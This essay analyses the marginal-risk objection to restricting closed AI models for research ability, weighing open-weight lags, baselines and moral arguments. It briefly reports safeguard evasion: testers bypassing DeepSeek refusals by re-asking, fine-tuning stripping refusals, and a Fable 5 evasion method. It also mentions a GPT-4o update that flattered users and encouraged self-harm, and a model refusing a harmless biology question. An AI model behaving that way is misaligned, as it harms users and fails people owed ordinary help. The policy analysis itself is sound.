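# Open-weight AI models and the marginal-risk objection to restricting research ability

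## The proposal to restrict research-capable models, and the objection to it

Some AI developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep their models closed, running them on their own computers and offering access only through a website or programming interface they control. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies whose closed models are among the most capable, limited some of those models' biology and cybersecurity abilities to customers they had vetted. The same reasoning can easily be extended to scientific research as a whole. A model that does research well can help with many kinds of harm, so perhaps access to a model should depend on how well it does research. Those who raise the marginal-risk objection to this proposal argue that open-weight models reach similar ability within months, so restricting closed ones hinders honest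 researchers a lot and prevents little harm.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how it responds to any input. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying one only requires downloading its weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source" because companies that publish weights often withhold the training data and code. Outsiders can then alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Licences do little to limit what people do with the weights. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

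With a closed model, every request travels to servers that the developer controls, and several safeguards depend on that. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, sets them out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*:

- Monitoring: the developer can scan traffic for signs of misuse, including patterns that show up only across many requests. Anthropic stores all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly for this purpose.
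- Classifiers: separate AI systems check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them.
- Account bans: the developer can ask who a customer is, and cut off one who breaks the rules.
- Withdrawal: the developer can pull a model from use, or repair it and put it back.

Publishing the weights permanently ends all four safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A developer can ship a filter with the model, but the user can switch it off. No central operator sees the requests, so nobody can watch for misuse or close an account. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can undo the change, and thousands of open-weight models with disabled safeguards already circulate. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined some hacking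 tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals without fine-tuning by asking again a few times.

Of these losses, the loss of the ability to withdraw a model is the easiest to see in practice. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues point out, the company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, worried about cyberattacks, forced a more drastic withdrawal by shutting down access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both returned on July 1. Fable 5 now had a classifier that blocks, in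 over 99% of cases, the method of evading safeguards that had prompted the shutdown. Nobody could have added that fix to a model that thousands of people had already copied.

Developers can build some protection into the weights themselves by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues judge that this protection lasts best when the filter removes an entire scientific domain. But that also sacrifices research ability in the domain, which makes it an awkward remedy for a model meant for science.

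Many users want this freedom from the developer's control. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a narrow task, and rely on it to stay the same. Safety researchers also use these models, because some of their experiments require access to the weights.

### Research ability as the trigger for a gate

In this debate, a gate is a rule that withholds a model or capability from the public, or limits it to vetted users, once someone judges it capable enough. Anthropic applies one by releasing the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public in June 2026, with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests, and risky cybersecurity requests, to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The arrangement continues with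 the November versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. OpenAI built a separate model for vetted users. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a system that helps scientists gather evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments. OpenAI offers it only to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, keep controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved staff.

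Both companies restrict access by field. General research ability is the broader skill of doing scientific work in any field, from choosing questions and designing experiments to carrying them out, finding faults and interpreting results. In an example Anthropic gives from protein design, Mythos 5 worked with specialist software and no human help. It chose where on a target a new protein should bind, picked and ran the design tools, and recovered when a step failed. Nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design.

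Nobody would call research ability dangerous in itself. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. The case for restricting research ability is that the need for expertise constrains many such paths at once. Someone developing a poison has to work out why an experiment failed, just as someone developing a medicine does.

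It is hard to tell legitimate research from misuse by the request alone. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Someone with bad intentions can describe the same work in the same words.

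Models can also acquire dangerous skills that nobody set out to give them. Anthropic tested its models on a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use as carriers. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They beat sophisticated models dedicated to proteins, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block to most of biology and chemistry, citing both concern about well-resourced malicious actors and models' improved ability at real scientific tasks.

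Another argument for a general trigger is that a list of dangerous fields reflects the dangers people already know about. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks of this kind. A restriction limited to pathogen research would not have addressed this danger.

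Existing policies come close to adopting such a trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic threshold that a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats the point at which AI agents gain strong autonomous research and engineering skills as a natural deadline for having safety, security and governance measures ready. The main worry in both cases is that AI will speed up AI development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, calls more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A trigger based on general research ability would be broader than one based on AI research and narrower than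 one based on overall capability.

Such a restriction is open to doubt even without considering open-weight models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues find substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises biological and chemical risk in practice, because material barriers to producing a weapon remain. They add that it is difficult to restrict harmful uses without hampering legitimate research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends tying access to verified users and purposes, and argues against controls based only on scientific field or terminology. Its other proposals include human approval for high-risk experiments and screening by the companies that supply materials, neither of which requires withholding a model.

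### The objection in six premises

The marginal-risk objection grants that research ability can do harm and disputes what a gate achieves. It got a hearing in June 2026, when the Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard and the University of Toronto, commented in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* that other models would match the two within months, and open-source ones slightly later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece on an AI news site, accepted that the threat was real but argued that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Both were talking about hacking. Carried over to research ability and set out in full, the argument runs like this:

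1. A gate is justified only by the harm it prevents compared with having no gate.
2. Open-weight models reach comparable research ability within months of closed ones.
3. They will do so whatever closed developers decide.
4. The months gained are worth little.
5. Once an open equivalent exists, the gate stops almost nobody who intends harm.
6. Meanwhile the gate burdens legitimate researchers.

Under this objection, the benefits of restricting research-capable models do not justify the drawbacks, and the capability threshold behind the restriction (the level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or prevents release) no longer serves a purpose.

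The objection takes its name from premise 1. Marginal risk is, roughly, the harm that a release adds to what would happen anyway. Developers already reason this way. Anthropic defended Fable 5's safeguards by pointing to uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other tools they have. It was concerned about help that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. A downloadable model that gives the same help is one of those other sources, so by Anthropic's own reasoning an open-weight equivalent weakens the case for the gate, though people disagree about how much.

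Premise 2 measures the lag during a period when closed developers were selling access to most of what they built, while premise 3 predicts what would happen if they stopped. Events in June 2026 bear on both. *Model Panic*, a polemic against restricting open models from the think tank R Street Institute, notes that the Chinese company Zhipu released its model GLM-5.2 one day after the Commerce Department's shutdown, and Transformer records that the weights followed within days. The shutdown plainly did not delay that release, but the release is weaker evidence for premise 3, because Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 while American closed models were on general sale. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for attempts at distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic evidently thinks that access to its models helps competitors catch up. If so, a gate could lengthen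 the lag that premise 2 measures.

The objector needs both premise 4, which covers the time before an open equivalent appears, and premise 5, which covers the time after. If defenders can do something valuable in the months before an open equivalent appears, restricting access may be worthwhile even though the restriction later becomes useless. AISI describes this lag as preparation time. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see merit in both sides. In their statement on cryptography, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they point out that American labs are not the only ones, but they still restricted access to their findings.

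Premise 6 has good support. Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A month later, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a harmless question about a laboratory method for breaking open cells, while four open-weight models gave answers that one expert judged to be good. That is only one prompt, but the premise can be accepted for the sake of argument, because a defender of the gate can admit the burden and still think the protection is worth it.

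The second half of the conclusion, about thresholds, requires an extra step. Anthropic defines a capability threshold as a level of ability that signals a meaningful increase in risk if the model stays under its existing safeguards. When anyone can already download a model with that ability, another one may add very little risk, in which case crossing the threshold no longer signals a meaningful increase. The conclusion follows only if the threshold had no other purpose.

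### How the length of the lag changes the conclusion

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on premise 2. Suppose a closed model reaches some level of research ability in January, and its developer restricts access to it for three years. The ability makes a certain attack feasible, and defenders who start in January need six months to protect themselves.

If an open-weight equivalent comes out after two months, in March, the defenders are a third of the way through their work. For the remaining 34 months, the gate blocks researchers while attackers use the open model, and the objection looks strong. If the equivalent takes eight months, the defenders finish two months before it arrives. The gate has then prevented the attack, but keeping it for another 28 months achieves little, and the developer would do better to lift it in September. If the equivalent takes three years, the gate protects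 people for as long as it lasts, and the objection fails at premise 2.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured an average lag of four months on a general index of capability since January 2026, which falls between the first two cases. The time needed to build the defence, six months in these cases, matters just as much. The two-month lag is long enough if defenders can block the attack in six weeks, but even the three-year lag is too short if the defence takes five years to build.

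## What marginal risk means and what it is compared with

Premise 1 of the objection is that only the harm a gate prevents can justify it. Measuring that harm means comparing a world with the gate to a world without it, but the premise doesn't specify which other models exist in both worlds. Depending on which models are assumed to exist, the estimated marginal risk can be grave or zero.

### Risk as a difference between two worlds

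Let H stand for expected harm. To find it, an analyst takes every bad outcome that might happen, multiplies its probability by its severity, and adds up the results. Let m be a model that a developer might release, and let B be the baseline, the state of the world without the release. Then:

marginal risk of m = H(B with m) − H(B)

"Marginal" here means additional, and the addition may be large. If a release raises expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 1,400, its marginal risk is 400. If expected deaths stay at 1,000, its marginal risk is zero, even if earlier AI models caused most of those deaths. Marginal risk can also be negative, because defenders may gain more from a model than attackers do. The same model can have a high marginal risk in March and almost none in September, because every release changes the baseline.

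### A framework for judging open releases

The usual way of applying this idea to AI comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper, written by 25 people from universities, companies and advocacy groups, aimed to advance the debate over whether publishing model weights was too dangerous. An earlier policy brief by some of the same people, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), had already urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. Much of the research at the time skipped that comparison. Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute that published a summary of the framework, called one MIT study a cautionary tale for this reason. The MIT researchers found that language models could give out information relevant to bioweapons, but people could already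 find such information online.

The framework has six steps. One of the cases that Kapoor and colleagues worked through was the use of AI to search software for security flaws:

1. Name the threat. The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or teams working for a government.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers had long used automatic tools to find flaws, some of them free.
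3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers, and some pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open-weight model.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any added risk. Defenders can run the same searches, and they have better access to their own systems.
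6. State the assumptions. The main one was that defenders would go on having better access than attackers to the best tools.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added little risk here. Using the same six steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of people without their consent. Open-weight models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce such images of specific people, users could easily get around the safeguards, and good defences were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against the six steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six of them. They added that an incomplete analysis could still be right, but that it did not show an increase in marginal risk.

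The favourable conclusion about hacking applied to the models of early 2024 and depended on the assumption in step 6. A developer can help make that assumption true by giving its best model to defenders first, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. So the framework also provides an argument for at least one kind of restriction on access, even though its use revealed little reason to fear open models.

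The framework's authors acknowledge that it cannot settle a release decision, because it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. The second limitation matters a good deal for general research ability, since any list of dangers will miss some, as the newly found weaknesses in cryptography show. Adding up the marginal risk of every listed misuse will therefore tend to underestimate the total.

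The objector can reasonably reply that an open-weight model with the same research ability would help with the unlisted misuses too, so restricting the closed model would not prevent those either. This argument works without a complete list of dangers, but only if the two models are equally good at research in fields where nobody has thought to test them.

### The US government's version

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict the ones then available (NTIA 2024). NTIA used marginal risk as its test, and most of the companies and organisations that sent comments approved of it, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla.

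According to NTIA's methods chapter, *Background*, a risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions. It must be greater with open-weight models than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models. And it must come from future open-weight models, in addition to the risk from those already released, which nobody can withdraw.

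NTIA found it hard to say whether any risk met all three. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a release might appear only after the release. NTIA's *Recommendations* therefore concluded that the evidence did not show restrictions were appropriate at the time, but did not rule them out for the future. The agency told the government to track the lag between closed and open models, which it called the "policymaking runway", and to treat the abilities of closed models as an early warning of what open ones would soon do.

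NTIA also cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an equally unsafe open model, a point that people who invoke marginal risk tend to leave out. NTIA used marginal risk to keep the government from treating open models more harshly than closed models with a similar balance of risks and benefits, not to show that the risk they share is acceptable.

Measurement of marginal risk lags behind the concept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still presents marginal risk as one way to assess open-weight releases, but Casper and colleagues list the extra risk of open-weight over closed models among the things that are still unclear.

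### Turning the comparison on a closed model

Kapoor et al. and NTIA asked whether to stop developers from publishing weights, and they included closed models in the baseline. The marginal-risk objection applies the same idea to restrictions on closed models, with open models in the baseline. This use is fair, but it changes the calculation in several ways.

A gate does not remove a model from the world. Vetted users still have it, and one of them might misuse it or let someone else in. The alternative to the gate is also milder than a release of weights, because the developer's safeguards still apply to public users. So the formula for premise 1 becomes:

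harm a gate prevents = H(B with m open to the public) − H(B with m gated)

Both terms include m. The result will usually be smaller than the marginal risk of publishing the same model's weights, and may be much smaller if the public version has good safeguards.

The swap also strengthens the objection in one respect. An attacker can substitute an open-weight model for an equally capable closed one more easily than the other way round, because a closed model's developer, unlike an open model's, may notice the attack and cut off access. An open model in the baseline therefore reduces the marginal risk of a closed release more than an equally capable closed model would reduce the marginal risk of an open release.

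NTIA's conclusions apply less well to restrictions on closed models. Under its first condition, the agency set aside any risk that open and closed models share equally, which made sense for a report on whether to single out open models. But that shared risk is exactly what matters when deciding whether to restrict a closed model, so NTIA's finding of insufficient evidence doesn't answer that question. The third condition, about models already in circulation, does apply, and it is the one the objection depends on.

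With closed models, developers can also reverse a wrong decision about access. A developer can limit a model to vetted users, see how they use it and then open it to more people, or open it first and restrict it later. It seems reasonable to require less evidence in advance for a decision this easy to undo, although the restriction still harms researchers who lose access in the meantime.

### Four baselines

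Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an analyst could measure marginal risk against the present state of the world or against other, "possibly hypothetical" baselines. People use at least four baselines in arguments about gates.

The no-AI baseline contains only older tools, such as textbooks and search engines. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5's safeguards came close to using it. The baseline of models available today adds every model that an attacker can already use, including downloadable ones. The baseline of models expected within a year adds forecasts of upcoming releases. The last baseline is a world in which every developer applies a gate, including those that now publish weights.

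An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a company is deciding whether to offer the public a new closed model that is very good at biology research. Suppose also that attackers always use the most helpful tool they can get and, for simplicity, that the company's safeguards would stop nobody. Attacks would cause 20 expected deaths a year if attackers had only textbooks and search engines, 30 with the open-weight models of two years ago, 90 with today's best open-weight models, and 100 with the new model or any model equal to it.

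| Baseline | Best tool attackers have without the release | Deaths a year without it | Deaths a year with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Textbooks and search engines | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Models available today | Today's best open-weight models | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Models expected within a year | An open-weight equal of the new model | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Every developer applies a gate | Open-weight models of two years ago | 30 | 100 | 70 |

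The release looks very risky in the first and last rows, slightly risky in the second and harmless in the third, even though the model and its users are the same in every row.

The figure of zero applies only after an equally capable open-weight model has arrived. If that takes nine months, the release causes 10 deaths a year for nine months, or about seven or eight deaths. An objector who uses this baseline has to count those deaths or explain why a gate would not have prevented them, which premise 4 is meant to do.

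The 70 in the last row assumes that gating began two years ago, before anyone published today's best open-weight models. Those models are now on thousands of computers, and attackers would still have them if every developer began gating tomorrow. A company that didn't gate would then add 10 deaths a year instead of 70, but it would add them for as long as the other developers would otherwise have kept gating. Over ten years that comes to 100 deaths, compared with seven or eight if an equally capable open-weight model was coming anyway.

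The right baseline depends on who is deciding and what they can change. A company deciding whether to gate a model cannot undo what its rivals have published, so the objector is right to start from today's models and take likely releases into account, as long as the comparison also counts the months before those releases arrive. Using a no-AI baseline for this decision would attribute to the company harm that other developers' models already make possible. The no-AI baseline is right for estimating how much danger AI adds in total, and therefore how much a society should spend on protecting itself.

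Unlike a company, a government can bind many developers at once. If it treats every developer's future releases as fixed, it ignores its own power to change them. The last baseline is therefore a serious option for a law, but only for the developers that the law can reach. NTIA acknowledged this limit when it wrote that restrictions on weights depend significantly on agreement between countries.

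A further difficulty arises when each side includes the other's models in its baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), advises developers of open-weight models to scale their precautions by comparison with the closed frontier. It calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit if a release exceeds the best closed models, but only lighter measures if it is well below them. The marginal-risk objection recommends that closed developers make the same comparison with open models. If both follow the advice, a closed developer can lift its restriction because an open equivalent is coming, and the open developer can then relax its precautions because a closed equivalent is on general sale. Each has assessed its own marginal risk correctly,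 yet in the example above 10 more people die each year than if both had held back.

Gating the closed model interrupts this. Tse and colleagues regard the added risk of an open release as minimal when the same capability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and a capability that only vetted users can reach is not accessible in that sense. A closed developer that keeps its model gated therefore raises the marginal risk that an open developer should find when it assesses its own release. Premise 3 covers how many open developers would act on that finding, though Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model and the company had completed its safety tests.

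### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example of the method in use comes from OpenAI, which was preparing in 2025 to publish its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wanted to know the most harm that someone could do with the model once it was released. The version OpenAI planned to publish refused dangerous requests, but users could remove the refusals. The researchers therefore made and tested a worst-case version that did not refuse and was as capable in biology as they could make it.

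Wallace and colleagues chose two kinds of baseline. One was a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, which represented what an attacker might get by evading a closed model's safeguards. The other was a group of open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The researchers said they gave such comparisons more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after publishing it.

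On four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. Against the open-weight models it did somewhat better:

- On practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, it was about level with Kimi K2.
- On spotting errors in published laboratory procedures, it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, and it was still worse than human experts.
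- On long written answers about biological threats, it was within the margin of error of all three.
- On troubleshooting questions that scientists wrote from procedures they had carried out themselves, it was clearly ahead of all three.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average the worst-case version did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

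Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability to what was freely available but would not significantly advance the frontier. These results were one factor in OpenAI's decision to publish. The researchers said that a full judgement of risk must also consider who the attackers are and what safeguards exist.

Wallace and colleagues compared a worst-case version of their own model, gpt-oss, with ordinary versions of the Chinese models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Most of the tests also used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, and some margins of error were several points wide. These weaknesses could push the result either way. A more basic problem is that the study measured test scores rather than the expected harm that the formula requires. A three-point lead on a virology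 test could mean no extra deaths or a great many, and nobody knows how to convert scores into deaths.

OpenAI's decision sets no precedent for the models that the objection to gates concerns, which are dangerous but add little risk because somebody else has published one just as dangerous. The company had judged that o3 fell below its High capability threshold, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating known biological threats. The worst-case gpt-oss therefore had fairly low ability in absolute terms, and it also added little to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of small steps brought open models to a dangerous level.

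### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Outside technical papers, people usually make the marginal-risk objection in moral terms, asking why a developer should hold back a useful model when someone else will release a similar one anyway. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for decades. Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if the country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses.

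Glover points out that this argument would also excuse working as a hired killer or a torturer, since someone else can always be found to do those jobs. Yet he thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help, because a full description of the act includes the fact that somebody else would do it otherwise. If every developer released a model whenever an equal one was about to come out anyway, those releases would make little difference.

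Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) largely supports the objector. It holds that an act harms people only if they would have been better off had the agent acted otherwise, which is the marginal-risk formula applied to a single agent. Parfit imagines that you can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If you do not save the life, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm, so you should save the arm. Likewise, a developer whose gate protects nobody should put its effort into something that does protect people, such as better defences.

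Another of Parfit's cases shows when restraint is worthwhile. A hundred people are in danger, and four rescuers can save them, but only if all four take part. Each rescuer could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Each should join the group, because leaving it would save fifty people but let a hundred die. Gating a model is similar, because a single open-weight release makes a capability available to everyone. If every other developer would hold back, the last one protects everybody by holding back too. But suppose one of the four rescuers is certain to stay at home. Then joining the other two saves nobody, and it would be better to go and save the fifty. The objector thinks a company that gates its model while others keep publishing weights is like a rescuer who joins the other two anyway.

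Parfit also gives the best reply to the objector. Two people, X and Y, shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, so if only the effects of each separate act counted, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose that three companies each have the new biology model from the example above, and all three release it in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its own release added nothing to the 100 deaths, even though the three releases together added 10.

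This reply has limits. The two killers achieve nothing worthwhile, whereas three companies that release a research model may also speed up the search for treatments. Under Parfit's principle, their releases are wrong only if together they do more harm than good, and marginal risk measures only the harm. The principle is also more useful for assigning blame than for preventing deaths. If Y will shoot regardless, X still ought not to shoot, but the man dies anyway. A defender of gates can therefore admit that a gate would save no one and still say that lifting it would be wrong. That position is coherent, but a government that has to justify the burden on researchers will probably want to know whether the gate saves lives.

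The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that moving from individuals to groups solves the problem. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he asks how a group's duty becomes the duty of any one member, and what the member should do when the two conflict. He also rejects assigning each person an equal share of the total harm, because that share doesn't show what would have happened if the person had acted differently. He thinks the puzzle usually rests on a mistake, because in many cases where each act seems to make no difference, it does make one.

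Glover thinks so too, for reasons that apply well to AI developers. Some effects are real but too small to notice. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has now caused any villager a noticeable loss, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover infers that when harm is a matter of degree, each act counts as a fraction of the total. Votes are different, because an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. A model released after an open-weight one still adds to the harm if it is somewhat cheaper to run, easier to use or less likely to make mistakes, even though the earlier release may look like the decisive vote.

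Glover also considers the side effects of the scientist's decision. By refusing the job, the scientist might make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Likewise, a developer that lifts its gate finds it harder to ask rivals or governments for restraint. Some side effects reinforce themselves. Glover calls these spirals, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. Developers may abandon gates in the same way, each citing the one before. In that case, companies that act on the belief that "someone else will release it anyway" help make it true.

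The objector can answer that side effects do not always count in favour of restraint. Glover describes a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospect of work, for whom taking the job might be right. He is also unimpressed by people who refuse to take part in something bad merely to avoid personal guilt, while others suffer as a result. If research ability is restricted, those who suffer may be patients waiting for treatments. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College, gives Glover's conclusion as the claim that an act that genuinely makes no difference is not wrong.

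The developer's excuse is good when its release makes no difference. That requires an equally able rival model that will be available to the same people at about the same time, and whose release was not prompted by the developer's own decision. The rival's release must also be close to certain. If there is a four in five chance that an equally able open-weight model appears this week, releasing the closed biology model adds two expected deaths a year instead of ten. If the chance is one in five, it adds eight.

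## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

A rival's release excuses a developer only if it comes at about the same time as the developer's own. Premise 2 of the objection is that open-weight models reach comparable ability within months. Several groups measured this lag in 2025 and 2026, and their results range from two to ten months. Much of the variation comes from their measuring different things.

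### Computing a lag

One of the simplest calculations comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over time. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the steps are:

1. Take the open-weight model's score and the day its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 2026.
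2. Find the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. That was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1.
3. Subtract one date from the other. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind.

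Raschka also gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag as of December 3, which was 93 days. The lag had been 64 days when the model was released 29 days earlier, and it kept growing because no better open-weight model had appeared. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for premise 2, because that is how long Fable 5.1's level of ability was available only in closed models. The 93-day figure is useful to people who rely on open-weight models, because it measures how dated their best option was.

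Some researchers average the lag over every day in a period, which usually gives a higher number than the lag at release. If each new open-weight model arrives two months behind closed models and stays the best open-weight model for four months, the lag grows from two months to six before dropping back to two, and the daily average is four.

The lag at release can also understate how far open-weight models trail. An open-weight model often overtakes several closed models at once, and this method counts the lag from the most recent one it matched. The older ones may have gone without an open equivalent for much longer. A lag also can't be measured until it ends. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index, and nobody knows yet how long an open-weight model will take to match that score.

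### The gap in months and the gap in ability

A lag in months does not measure how much better the best closed model is on a given day. When Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the programmer Willison (2026), reported that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index. Only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher, at 58. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. The two gaps may not be strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, but American companies had also released several stronger models during those six weeks.

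The gap in score is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. If closed models improve by five points a month and open-weight models are four months behind, the gap is 20 points. If progress then doubles to ten points a month and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 40 points. Someone who looked only at the lag would miss this increase.

When progress is fast, a four-month gate keeps a bigger advantage from attackers than it would when progress is slow. But attackers also gain more ability at once when an equivalent open-weight model arrives, and defenders have had no more time to prepare.

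### How capability indices work

All these calculations need a single number for each model, though models take many different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

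p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. In May 2026, those results covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). CAISI gives equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI scales its ability scores so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. In May, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 800 points and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, had about 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time.

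A plain average of test scores can make open-weight models look as if they have caught up when the best closed models are close to full marks, because scores bunch together near 100%. Improving from 90% to 95% more than doubles a model's odds of success, while improving from 50% to 55% raises them by about a fifth, yet each counts as a five-point gain in the average. The blog post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* suggests this could be why the lag collapses at the end of one widely shared chart, and it gets a noticeably different curve using Epoch AI's index instead.

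### Measurements of general ability

Epoch AI's index also combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months over almost three years. The average gap was about seven points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The newer figure of four months covers January to May 2026, when the gap averaged eight points.

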